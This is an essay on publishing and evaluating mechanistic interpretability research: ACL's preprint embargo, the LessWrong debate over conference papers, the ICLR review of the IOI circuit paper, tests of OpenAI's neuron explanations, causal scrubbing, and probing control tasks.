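The student could have posted before July 3, but she would have had to declare the post when she submitted, leave it out of her references and stop publicizing it. She also could not have updated it, except to correct someone's name. ACL banned updates to prevent "flag planting", in which authors put up a placeholder early to claim an idea and fill it in later. But the ban also covered honest corrections, so if a commenter had found a mistake in August, she could not have fixed it without breaking the rule.

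The ACL's rule suited researchers who finished a paper, submitted it and discussed it afterwards. Circuits researchers often posted their work first and revised it in response to comments. They could avoid the rule by submitting to ICLR, NeurIPS or ICML instead.

The embargo was meant to protect double-blind review. Reviewers may favor a paper if they know it comes from a famous laboratory, and a preprint makes that easy to find out. Critics replied that the rule hurt early-career researchers, who needed to promote their work and risked someone else publishing a similar result while theirs was under embargo.

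ACL (2024) adopted a new policy on January 12 of that year, and ARR applied it from the cycle with a February 15 deadline. Papers already in the December 2023 cycle stayed under the old rule until that date, according to NAACL's *Anonymity policy changes* (2024). The submitted paper must still be anonymous, but authors can now post and discuss a version with their names on it at any time.

Authors still have some reason not to publicize their papers. ACL gives unpublicized papers priority in borderline decisions and reserves special awards for them. When the policy changed, ACL Rolling Review also reminded authors that sharing work widely makes it harder to recruit reviewers who don't know who wrote it. This would be especially hard for an essay published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, because many of the people best qualified to review it would already have read it.

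Pranav, Storks and Lauscher (2026), in *The Double Bind*, studied what happened next. Among papers published at ACL venues, the share with an arXiv preprint available during review rose from 19.9% in 2023 to 39.3% in 2024 and 47.8% in 2025. The real figures are probably higher, because the researchers counted only arXiv preprints that appeared before the submission deadline. This leaves out preprints posted during review, as well as forum posts and web essays. Preprinting had also been growing before the change, though more slowly.

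They found some evidence that reviewers favor famous laboratories. In about 1,900 ARR reviews, reviewers who knew the authors gave higher scores to papers from elite institutions, but not to papers from elsewhere. The difference was 0.43 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. Reviewers who knew the authors also wrote lower-quality reviews.

Yet few of the 75 NLP researchers whom Pranav and colleagues surveyed, or the 14 they interviewed, were sorry to lose the anonymity period. One graduate student observed that better-resourced institutions could get around it by finishing a paper a month early and posting it before the period began. The sample is small and made up of volunteers, but the observation fits the rule's wording. The rule put the most pressure on people who finished close to the deadline, and a student working alone is more likely to do that than a large team.

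### Is a paper worth the extra work?

Safety researchers have argued about this at length on LessWrong. David Krueger, an academic machine-learning researcher, urged colleagues outside academia to write up their work properly and submit it to machine-learning venues. He recalled them answering that they could already talk to everyone they wanted to reach, did not know how to write such papers, and had no time to learn. Krueger replied that people they had never met might have useful expertise, and that machine-learning researchers were becoming more interested in safety. He concluded that funders should pay only for "legible" outputs, meaning work that outsiders can read and assess.

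He also suggested, more cynically, that researchers who do not publish protect themselves from competition, because anyone who wants to enter the area has to talk to them. Other commenters found this implausible, since anyone can follow a link to a forum post, while some journals charge for access. They thought it more likely that people find academic writing tedious and so exaggerate how much work it takes.

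A full-time alignment researcher argued against Krueger's proposal. He said that for some people and projects, aiming at a machine-learning conference would cut by at least half the time left for doing research and explaining it to others in the field. The loss would be worse if the conference also influenced which problems they chose. He had published no peer-reviewed papers on alignment in two years. Instead, he reached neuroscientists through blog posts and emails, and one of them told him he might be the first person, apart from close collaborators and referees, to have read a paper in detail.

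Supporters of publishing answered that he was unusually energetic, and that a junior researcher without a PhD could not expect the same reception. They also thought individual authors were the wrong people to judge whether publishing was worth the extra work, because authors do that work while readers get most of the benefit. Authors will therefore publish less than the field needs.

The evidence that academics had trouble with forum posts was only anecdotal. One participant had shown forum articles to machine-learning researchers, who either assumed there must be a reason they had never heard of the author or could not connect the ideas to code and mathematics well enough to judge them. Another, who worked in mainstream machine learning and disliked academic writing, still found LessWrong research harder to understand. Nobody in the debate had counted how many academics read forum posts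 or the average conference paper.

Both sides saw merit in arXiv, which lets researchers publish in paper form without waiting for reviewers, but also without getting their comments. Time spent on a paper can also improve the work, as part of Rice and Manheim's 150 hours did. The delay at ACL conferences matters less than it did before 2024. The student's post is public from July, and she can start another project while the reviewers read. Submitting takes her up to a month of writing and some days in September answering reviews. That time is not worth spending if everyone who could use her circuit already reads LessWrong, but it probably is if some of them only read papers.

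## What did conference reviewers say about circuits papers?

One of the first two circuits papers at a major machine-learning conference shows that a critical reviewer can make a big difference. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, identifies who receives something in a sentence. ICLR accepted the paper for its 2023 conference, along with Nanda's grokking study. A researcher who had helped the authors respond to their reviewers later assessed the paper on the Alignment Forum, writing that a critical reviewer had been right and that the episode had raised his opinion of academic peer review.

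### How GPT-2 small picks a name

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John" as the next word. Mary is the indirect object and John is the subject, so the researchers called the task indirect object identification, or IOI. They generated test sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name the higher probability 99.3% of the time.

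A person could solve the task by listing the names so far (Mary, John, John), crossing out any name that occurs twice, and saying the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that the model does roughly this, with a different group of attention heads for each step.

At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before. At the last word, "to", *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for subject) use this information to make the *name mover heads* attend less to "John". The name mover heads copy the names they attend to into the prediction, so they mostly copy "Mary".

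The repeat-detecting heads seem to pass on the position of the repeated name much more than the name itself. When the researchers patched in these heads' output from sentences where the first "John" stood in a different place, the model's preference for the right name dropped sharply, at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Patching in a different repeated name at the same position produced less than 8% of that drop.

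Some of the repeat-detecting heads were induction heads, the kind Olsson and colleagues had found continuing repeated text. In this circuit, they help signal that a name has appeared before. Wang and colleagues did not find out how the heads do this, and did not have time for some checks on them and on the duplicate token heads.

The researchers worked backward from the prediction, first finding the heads that affect it directly, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on. They used path patching, a version of activation patching that replaces only what one head sends directly to a chosen part of the model. The replacement came from a sentence with three unrelated names, which contains no answer to copy. If the preference for "Mary" dropped, the head was sending something useful along that path.

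The researchers were surprised that removing all the name mover heads at once reduced the preference for the right name by only 5%. Other heads took over the copying, and the researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. They were also surprised to find two heads that reduce the preference for the right name, and guessed that these lower the model's loss when it is wrong by making it less confident. With these and some supporting heads, the circuit had 26 attention heads in seven classes.

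### Three tests of the circuit

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues had to run it without the model's other attention heads. They removed those heads by mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over a set of sentences. In earlier versions of the work, they averaged over IOI sentences, all of which repeat a name. The average therefore still contained the information that some name had occurred twice, so removing the heads that detect repeats seemed to do little harm. They then switched to averaging over sentences with three different names, which removes that information too.

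"Interpretability in the Wild" measured performance by the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56, which corresponds to making the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

To test *faithfulness*, they compared the full model's average logit difference with the circuit's. The circuit's average was 0.46 lower, or 87% of the full model's. At the circuit's average, "Mary" is about 22 times as likely as "John".

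A circuit can pass a faithfulness test and still leave out much of what the model does. If a model has two identical circuits for a task, either of which is enough, a researcher who finds only one will measure perfect faithfulness. *Completeness* is meant to catch this by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then checking that the two still perform alike. Here, removing all the heads in the known circuit leaves an empty circuit that can't do the task, while the full model can still do it using the second circuit.

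There were far too many possible sets of heads to test them all, so Wang and colleagues first removed random sets and then whole classes. The circuit and the model still behaved similarly. They then searched for the most damaging sets one head at a time, and found some that produced a gap between the two of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes and usually made no obvious sense. So the model had ways of doing the task that the circuit did not include.

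*Minimality* is the criterion that every head in the circuit is needed. For each head, the researchers found a situation in which removing it changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the model's original score. This threshold is low, and they conceded that some heads contribute little.

The researchers also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and those that work against the right answer. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's. Judged on faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit would therefore have seemed the better explanation. The larger circuit did better when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but both did badly when a targeted search chose which heads to remove.

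None of these tests covers the whole of GPT-2 small, because the researchers left its MLPs, the layers that process each token separately, running in all of them. When they removed all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. The 26 heads explain only the attention heads' part in the task, and the MLPs' part remains unexplained.

The researchers also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by ruling out repeated names, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, and the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated John's name instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. One author thought of this attack in about an hour. The researchers admitted that someone could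 have found it without knowing the circuit.

### What the ICLR reviewers objected to

As at ACL venues, each ICLR paper gets at least three reviews and a meta-review. A senior area chair confirms the meta-review before the program chairs release the decision, according to lecture notes from Skoltech, a Russian technical university. Authors can revise their paper during review. Under ICLR's 2027 submission policies, reviewers judge whether convincing evidence supports the main claims and whether the finding is new, unexpected and important. ACL reviewers score similar qualities as soundness and excitement.

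The critical reviewer objected mostly to the IOI paper's evidence. One objection was about the task definition. In the November 2022 arXiv version, Wang and colleagues wrote that the example sentence "should be completed with 'Mary'", and defined the task as predicting the recipient's name. But their tests measured whether the model preferred "Mary" to "John", a weaker requirement.

In the paper, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences, but the right name's average probability was only 49%. Much of the remaining probability must have gone to words other than the two names. A model that gave "Mary" 5% and "John" 0.14% would have about the same logit difference as one that gave them 49% and 1.4%, although the first would rarely output "Mary". A circuit that explains the logit difference therefore explains why the model ranks one name above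 the other, but may not explain why it outputs a name at all.

A close reader of the arXiv version could have worked this out, since it reports both measures. But the opening description was misleading. The researcher who helped with the rebuttal recalled that the authors clarified it only near the end of the review, thanks to this reviewer.

The reviewer answered the authors' rebuttal with another criticism, this time of the faithfulness measure. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit difference over all their sentences, once for the model and once for the circuit, and compared the two averages. Errors in opposite directions can then cancel out, as they do in this invented example with two prompts:

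| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's logit difference | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Circuit's logit difference | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Size of the circuit's error | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The circuit's logit difference is off by 2 on each prompt, and it is higher where the model's is lower. The circuit still looks perfectly faithful when only the averages are compared, because they are equal. Writing M for the model's logit difference on a prompt and C for the circuit's, the authors measured |average(M) − average(C)|, which is 0 here. The alternative, average(|M − C|), is 2.

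Real prompts vary enough for this to matter. In a forum post that accompanied the paper, the authors reported that the logit difference had a standard deviation of about 40% and said they had no good explanation for it. They thought the model probably used slightly different circuits for different templates. The researcher who helped with the rebuttal also wrote that the circuit does not perform well on the alternative measure, but he gave no figure.

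He nevertheless defended measuring the average preference, because the task was about preferring one name to the other. Some of the variation between prompts may also be noise, which a researcher doesn't need to explain to understand why a model performs well. Redwood Research made the same argument about causal scrubbing, a stricter test that its researchers developed partly because of the IOI work. He added that the argument fails if the aim is to understand the model's mistakes, because a circuit that matches the average may not explain the prompts the model gets wrong.

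Both measures are reasonable, but they support different claims. The average shows that 26 heads can produce most of the model's preference for the right name, but not that the circuit behaves like the model on any particular sentence. Many readers would take an explanation of how GPT-2 small performs the task to mean the latter. As with the definition, the reviewer had found that the wording didn't match what the number showed.

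The program chairs posted a comment on the paper saying that the reviewers were mainly concerned about a thin limitations section and a few overstated or poorly supported claims. The chairs asked the authors to discuss the limitations more critically and to either justify their claims or stop overstating them. An area chair may well have drafted this comment. In the November arXiv version, the paragraph on limitations lists two: the researchers did not understand several components, and GPT-2 small is far smaller than the leading models. That paragraph omits the targeted search that broke the completeness test, though the search appears elsewhere in the paper.

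The researcher who helped with the rebuttal said the review process considerably toned down several other strong claims. His praise of the reviewer is more believable because he was on the authors' side of the exchange, though he wrote his whole assessment quickly, in about an hour and a half. His account is good evidence that this reviewer improved this paper, but not of how often reviewers do so.

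The chairs' summary does not list the small model or the artificial task among the main concerns, although circuits researchers might have expected ML reviewers to object to both. The forum assessment covered both in more detail. Its author was torn about the task because the researchers had picked a behavior that looked easy to explain. They acknowledged this and called it "streetlight interpretability", after the idea of searching where the light is good. He worried that several early studies of this kind had drawn attention away from the messier things models do, such as memorizing phrases.

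He also distrusted high percentages in circuits work generally. Suppose a model's prediction error is 2.1 nats, random guessing gives 10, and a proposed explanation gives 2.6. The explanation recovers 7.4 of the 7.9 nats between guessing and the model, or 93.7%. But an error of 2.6 might be typical of a model a hundredth or a thousandth the size. If only the best models show the behavior researchers care about, the missing 6.3% could account for all of that behavior.

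Another researcher on the forum called the paper one of their favorite interpretability papers of 2022, but did not find it easy to read. They guessed that trying to conform to peer review had hurt the paper somewhat, and recommended other material for learning the techniques.

### Why the number of heads changed

*Interpretability in the Wild* (the IOI paper) describes 26 attention heads in its arXiv version, but 28 in its abstracts on the ICLR and NeurIPS 2022 websites. The NeurIPS abstract belongs to a workshop version. Both conference abstracts also say the task "requires logical reasoning", a claim missing from the arXiv abstract. A reader who knew about the critical reviewer could easily assume that the authors had cut the two heads and the claim about logical reasoning in response.

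The dates make this unlikely. Papers for ICLR 2023 were due in September 2022, and the reviews came out on November 5. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, a two-part video with three of the authors, Nanda described the circuit as having 26 heads and encouraged viewers to apply to a Redwood Research program by November 13. The 26-head version therefore existed no more than eight days after the reviews appeared. In that time the authors would have had to respond to the reviews, revise the paper and record more than an hour of video, which Nanda then edited.

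More probably, the 28-head abstract came first, and the conference sites kept the text the authors submitted in September. The authors may have revised the circuit for their own reasons. For example, they changed their ablation method at some point, which could have changed which heads qualified. They also seem to have dropped the phrase about logical reasoning before any reviewer could have asked them to, so some of the toning down probably wasn't a response to reviews.

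### Four other papers

The following four papers are not a representative sample, so they cannot be used to estimate an acceptance rate. None is a confirmed rejection, and the selection leans toward work that did well. Two are about steering, which means changing a model's activations to alter what it writes. Steering does not require finding a circuit, but research on it developed in the same alignment community as circuits research and uses many of the same methods.

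| Paper | Venue and outcome | Revisions and reception |
|---|---|---|
| Automated circuit discovery (Conmy and colleagues) | NeurIPS 2023: accepted as a spotlight | After acceptance, the authors fixed a bug affecting a comparison |
| Copy suppression (McDougall and colleagues) | BlackboxNLP 2024, an ACL workshop: accepted | The title changed from one attention head to a "motif" |
| Activation addition (Turner and colleagues) | Version prepared for ICLR 2025; a co-author lists the work as a preprint | The authors weakened a claim about side effects and conceded that other methods score higher |
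| Contrastive activation addition (Rimsky and colleagues) | ACL 2024 main conference: accepted | Outstanding Paper Award, and an area award for ethics, bias and fairness |

The revisions are weaker evidence of what reviewers said than the IOI reviews are. Authors may change a paper because a reviewer demanded it, a colleague commented, or they had second thoughts.

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues tried to standardize the kind of search that had found the IOI circuit. Arthur Conmy had also worked on the IOI paper. A researcher chooses prompts and a measure of the behavior, then uses activation patching to find which parts of the model matter. In one test on GPT-2 small, the team's algorithm kept 68 of about 32,000 connections between components, and earlier researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

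NeurIPS made the paper a spotlight, a distinction for a minority of accepted papers. Conmy announced this on arXiv and said the team was preparing a new manuscript that fixed a bug behind the very low performance of "16H", apparently one of the methods they had compared with their own. If so, the bug had made their method look better than it should have, and the reviewers had accepted the paper without noticing. The team uploaded another version on October 28, 2023, three weeks after the previous one.

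The IOI paper left unexplained why two heads pushed against the right name. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of them, head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7), and found that it has one main job across all kinds of text. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head lowers that word's score. This stops the model from copying too readily and makes its confidence more accurate overall, but it works against the right answer when that answer is a name from earlier in the sentence. According to the abstract on the NeurIPS 2023 site, the researchers could explain 76.9% of the head's effect.

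The October 2023 preprint was subtitled "Comprehensively Understanding an Attention Head" and marked "Under review". In the version published in the BlackboxNLP proceedings in November 2024, McDougall and colleagues presented copy suppression as a "motif in language model attention heads". This claim is broader than the preprint's, so authors do not always narrow their claims before publication. The title also kept the word "Comprehensively", although the 2023 abstract left 23.1% of the head's effect unexplained. Yonatan Belinkov, who had urged circuits researchers the year before to submit to ACL venues, co-edited the proceedings.

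### A steering method and its successor

The wording changed most clearly in the steering work. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues first presented their method on LessWrong, then described it in *Activation Addition* (2023). To make a model friendlier, they record its activations at one layer for the words "Love" and "Hate" and subtract the second set from the first. They multiply the difference by a chosen strength and add it to the model's activations while it answers another prompt. Given "I hate you because", the steered model continued with a declaration of love. The method needs no training, and two words of input are enough.

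Turner and his co-authors posted five versions on arXiv between August 2023 and October 2024. One abstract claimed that the method controls general properties of the output "without damaging the model's performance". It also called the method the first alignment method to need neither training data nor gradient descent (the usual procedure for training a network), but with a question mark after "first".

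In the version prepared for ICLR 2025, *Activation Addition* has a new title and a more modest abstract. The authors now claim only that the method "sometimes" preserves performance on unrelated tasks, and they admit that it is not state of the art. They explain that it at first seemed best at reducing toxic language and at one kind of sentiment control, but that stronger methods had since come out and it did less well in their own standardized tests.

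Those tests support the weaker claims. On prompts that tend to provoke toxic replies, steering lowered the toxicity score by 20%, from 0.127 to 0.101, compared with 29% for the best competing method. On posts from an abusive online message board, steering lowered toxicity by only 6%, compared with 37% for the best method, and made the output much less fluent, raising the disfluency score from 19.3 to 48.0. Steering did have a negligible effect on unrelated factual questions, so "sometimes" is a fair summary.

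The revision was incomplete, though, because the discussion section of the same version still contained the claim that the experiments suggest steering can redirect a model "without damaging general performance". A careful reviewer could have objected to that sentence for the same reason the ICLR reviewer objected to the IOI paper's definition.

The related method did better with ACL reviewers. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2024), by Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues including Turner, was in the main ACL proceedings and won two awards there. This is only one paper, but it is evidence against the idea that NLP reviewers would not value work from the alignment community. It also appeared in August 2024, at the first main ACL conference after the anonymity period ended, when authors no longer had to choose between posting early and submitting to ACL.

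### Overclaiming and the lack of a common test

Overstatement is the best-documented objection to these papers. The IOI reviewers made this objection directly, and the activation addition paper addressed the same concern, whether or not a reviewer had raised it. A reviewer can make it fairly easily by reading a paper's claims and numbers closely, but finding the bug in the automated-discovery comparison would probably have required reading or running the code.

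The tests themselves are harder to judge. Wang and colleagues had to devise their own versions of faithfulness, completeness and minimality, so their reviewers were assessing both a new circuit and a new way of grading circuits. In 2026, Lan and colleagues wrote that the field still had no standard system for auditing its experiments. They described two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behavior. A third study then found that each was partly correct, but that their results couldn't be compared because their methods differed. A reviewer who received only one of those papers could have checked every claim against its evidence and still had no way to discover the conflict.

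## What does each side say is wrong with the other's evidence?

Critics complain that circuits researchers pick their own examples, leave out baselines, study toy tasks and rarely test an explanation against a rival. Circuits researchers complain that academic interpretability rewards novelty and benchmark scores, finds mostly correlations, and gives little insight into the algorithms a model runs. Some well-known work on each side deserves these complaints. But much of the strictest criticism has come from researchers in the same community, and both communities have built tests for their own faults.

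### Complaints about circuits research

Many researchers interpret a neuron, a single unit of the network, by reading the passages that activate it most. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in 2021 that this can mislead, because the top passages in one dataset may suggest a different meaning from those in another. A web essay that presents a few striking passages adds to the risk, since readers cannot tell how many neurons the authors looked at before finding a clear one.

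The IOI study used template sentences, so it is open to the complaint about toy tasks. But it also compared its circuit with a simpler one, so the complaint about untested rivals does not apply.

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher who posts on the forums as scasper, has criticized circuits research. In a 2023 sequence of posts, he argued that researchers should show that interpretability tools work on practical engineering tasks. In comments on other people's posts, he writes that the research has not produced successes to match the effort put into it. He adds that people have made similar hopeful arguments for more than seven years, and that other safety techniques often do better.

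Casper's criticism is mainly about usefulness. It does not show that any published circuit is wrong, because researchers can describe a circuit correctly and still find no use for it. The criticism is still relevant to the evidence, because a tool that fixes a real fault has passed a test that its inventor did not design.

Saphra and Wiegreffe, arguing the academic side, write that circuits researchers often reinvent NLP methods, rediscover existing findings, and repeat old debates about correlation and causation. Circuits researchers now use linear probes and sparse autoencoders, which are open to earlier criticisms of probing, including that it lacks causal grounding.

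They also describe a stricter standard, under which an explanation must cover the whole causal path from input to output. An explanation based on induction heads falls short because a researcher would still need to explain how the model recognizes that a sequence repeats, and how it gets from attending to an earlier B to predicting B. Most early circuits work would fail this standard, as would most probing studies. Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge that circuits researchers have backed up their claims about attention heads with causal tests more often than earlier NLP researchers did.

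### Testing OpenAI's neuron explanations

OpenAI's neuron explanations gave academics an unusually large set of web-published claims to test. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to explain neurons in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. OpenAI published the study, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, on its website on May 9, 2023.

*Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht's (2024) notes for a university class, describes the method's three steps. The researchers first showed a language model some text with a neuron's activation on each token, and asked for a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then used the explanation to guess the neuron's activations on ten passages, five containing tokens that activated the neuron very strongly and five random. Finally, they scored the explanation by the correlation between the guessed and real activations.

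Bills and colleagues produced explanations for about 300,000 neurons, but only about 1,700 of the explanations scored 0.8 or higher. They took such a score to mean that, according to GPT-4, the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's behavior when it is strongly active.

In their BlackboxNLP paper *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested a sample of 300 of these high-scoring explanations. They treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on everything that fits the description and on nothing else. The claim is wrong if a phrase fits the explanation but doesn't activate the neuron (a false positive), or if a phrase activates the neuron but isn't covered by the explanation (a false negative).

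To look for false positives, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and put them into sentences. To look for false negatives, they searched a large collection of text for phrases that activated the neuron, and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fit the explanation. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid, and excluded the rest.

On average, the neurons activated on 64% of the phrases that fit their explanations (precision). Of the phrases that activated a neuron, 50% fit its explanation (recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56, compared with 0 when the researchers paired explanations with random neurons. The explanations were therefore informative but missed a lot. For example, a neuron that supposedly detected four-digit years responded to "1959" in a sentence about Castro but not to "2003" in another sentence.

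Huang and colleagues also explain how a poor explanation can get a high score. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand mentions 2001, five random passages have about a 0.5% chance of including one, so OpenAI's scoring would almost never reveal the error, while a test that deliberately includes 2001 would.

Their standard is stricter than the original claim in one respect, because they counted any activation above zero, while Bills and colleagues were describing what activates a neuron strongly. Faint responses to unrelated words may account for some of the low recall, but they do not explain why neurons so often failed to respond to the things they supposedly detect.

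### Did the neurons affect the model's answers?

A neuron can respond to years without playing any part in how the model reasons about them. To test whether a neuron plays a part, Huang and colleagues used an interchange intervention, also called activation patching. For example, they might run the model on "The year after 2023 is" while giving a neuron the activation it has for "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron supplies the year, the model should answer 2001.

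They chose tasks about numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which covered about 80,000 of the explanations. For each concept, they swapped larger and larger groups of neurons, starting with those whose explanations scored highest. On most tasks, swapping these neurons changed the answer about as often as swapping randomly chosen ones, though the neurons for numbers did better than chance.

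The researchers got far better results on every task when they instead picked the neurons whose activations most closely tracked the concept in the test sentences. In the model's first layer, the top 20% of these neurons accounted for 80% of the causal effect. This method had the advantage of using the test sentences themselves, but its results show that neurons with causal effects existed and that OpenAI's scores did a poor job of finding them. The researchers never found a task where changing a single neuron changed the model's behavior, so they doubted that single neurons were the right thing to explain.

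OpenAI had acknowledged these weaknesses itself. In the company's announcement (reposted by AI Singapore, 2024), Leike, Wu and colleagues warned that even high-scoring explanations might do very poorly on unusual text, because they only describe a correlation. They also acknowledged that most explanations scored poorly and that GPT-4 wrote worse ones than people did. The study's statement of contributions credits one researcher with noticing that explanations were too broad, and others with ablation experiments.

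The NLP researchers added a measurement of how often the best explanations failed. They could do this because OpenAI had released the explanations, and two of OpenAI's authors, William Saunders and Henk Tillman, discussed the test with them. The two ways of publishing worked well together here, but anyone who relied on the explanations between May and September 2023 didn't have the error rates.

Researchers have since applied the same method to the features of sparse autoencoders. According to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025), they often use causal interventions as the final test of whether these features are meaningful. The original scores lacked this kind of test.

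### Interpretability as a natural science

Circuits researchers had defended their kind of evidence from the start. In "Zoom In", the 2020 essay that opened the Circuits thread, Chris Olah and colleagues noted that the field had no agreed way to judge interpretability work. Machine-learning researchers tended to want a metric, while human-computer interaction researchers tended to want user studies. Olah and colleagues proposed studying a network as biologists study an organism, by making claims about it that an experiment could prove false.

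They argued that this is practical for a small circuit. Someone who understands one should be able to predict what will happen if they edit its weights, the numbers a network learns in training. If the prediction fails, the explanation is wrong. They accepted that claims about small circuits cover much less than claims about a whole model, but hoped researchers could eventually combine them into larger ones.

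This is a good answer to anyone who demands a benchmark score, since a biologist who describes a new kind of cell does not have to outperform earlier biologists. But it does not justify hand-picked examples, because the biologist still has to report how many specimens they examined. An explanation also isn't well tested just because someone could test it.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research tried to turn this ideal into a general procedure with causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues published on the Alignment Forum in December 2022. The method tests an explanation by replacing activations in every way that should make no difference if the explanation is correct.

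Take a simplified explanation of the IOI circuit, in which some heads report only the position of the repeated name, the name mover heads use that report to copy the other name, and nothing else matters. The test would go roughly like this:

1. The researchers write down what information each part of the model supposedly carries, and which parts supposedly do not matter.
2. They run the model on a test sentence. Where a head supposedly reports only the position of the repeated name, they replace its output with its output from a different sentence, chosen at random from those with the repeated name in the same position.
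3. Where a part supposedly does not matter, they use its output from any random sentence.
4. They apply the same rule to whatever feeds into each part, working back toward the input. One run can therefore combine activations from many sentences.
5. They repeat this over the whole dataset and compare the model's loss (its prediction error) with its normal loss.

If the explanation is right, the swaps remove only information the model was not using for the task, so the loss barely changes. If the head also passes on the name itself, the swaps scramble the name and the loss goes up.

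Causal scrubbing makes it hard to leave something out of an explanation by accident. It replaces the activation of any part that supposedly does not matter with one from a random sentence, so the part cannot keep supplying information about the original sentence. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, had at first replaced the activations of the heads they left out with averages that still revealed that a name was repeated.

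A vague explanation can still pass causal scrubbing. Suppose a researcher claims that every part of the model uses everything in the sentence. The test can then replace the model's activations only with activations from the same sentence, so nothing changes and the claim passes perfectly. The test can reject a false explanation, but readers still have to judge whether one that passes explains anything.

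The researcher who helped answer the IOI paper's reviewers wrote that causal scrubbing, a test first published on a forum, suggested the circuit was incomplete in important ways. The result had passed peer review at ICLR, but the reviewers could hardly have asked for this test, since it did not exist when the experiments were done.

Researchers often summarize this kind of test as the percentage of loss recovered:

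(random loss − explained loss) ÷ (random loss − model loss)

This is how the explanation in that researcher's example, with a loss of 2.6 nats, scored 93.7%. The figure is inflated because the scale starts at random guessing, so the explanation gets credit for things even a weak language model learns, such as which words are common. If the scale started at the loss of a much smaller model, which might also be 2.6, the same explanation would recover 0%. A percentage of recovered loss therefore means little without the losses themselves and the loss of a smaller model.

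### Complaints about academic interpretability

When a reader on a forum asked why AI safety researchers usually dismissed academic interpretability, Neel Nanda replied that he had rarely found it interesting or useful, though he admired some papers and had not read widely in the field. He thought many academics focused on attractive abstractions, such as syntax trees and formal grammars, without tying them closely enough to what happens inside a model. He said others judged an explanation by whether people found it helpful, which he thought was a fairly boring measure and not very relevant to mechanistic work.

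He also blamed incentives. Working out an algorithm is hard, often gives qualitative results and does not fit a benchmark, so it is difficult to publish. A good supervisor might reasonably steer a doctoral student away from it. The ACL organizers partly share this complaint about the academic system, since they had to tell reviewers not to demand record scores.

Nanda was unsure of all this, and said another coherent explanation was "it's actually great and I'm just being a chauvinist". His comment is evidence of how a leading circuits researcher saw the other field, but it is not a survey of that field's work.

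His complaint about algorithms fits many probing studies. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information in some form, but this does not show how the model computed it or whether the model uses it.

The induction-heads study showed how one attention head uses another's output. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who come from the NLP side, agree that this went beyond earlier work describing heads one at a time.

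### How NLP researchers checked their probes

NLP researchers had already found another problem with probes, which can do well by learning the task themselves during training. For example, a probe may memorize that "walk" is a verb, regardless of what the model represents about the sentence. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, some poorly designed probes appeared to extract more information from random embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) than from trained ones.

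*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. Researchers give every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. "Walk" might always be labeled an adjective and "river" a verb. They then train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a high score suggests that the probe is good at memorizing.

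The difference between the two results is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe has 95% accuracy on parts of speech and 90% on random labels, its selectivity, the difference between the two, is only 5 points, so the 95% is weak evidence about the model. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang found that simple linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. They compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on skill as well as materials, rather than to thermometers, as others had.

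Other NLP researchers soon objected that the control task gives each word only one label, whereas "love" can be a noun or a verb (Pimentel et al., 2020, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*). The best way to do the task is therefore simply to memorize each word's label, which makes it quite unlike real language.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported a probe that scored about 94% on parts of speech and 74% on the random labels. It had the lowest selectivity of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests had suggested it was the most selective. The paper questioned the assumption that a model's activations cannot help with a random task. Activations usually reveal which word is present, which is all the control task requires.

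Control tasks are an imperfect check, but researchers still use them. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies them to part-of-speech tagging, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, now includes them. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), researchers studying directions in a model's activations write that their own subfield lacks the discipline that probing researchers developed. They borrowed the random-label control and added one with random directions.

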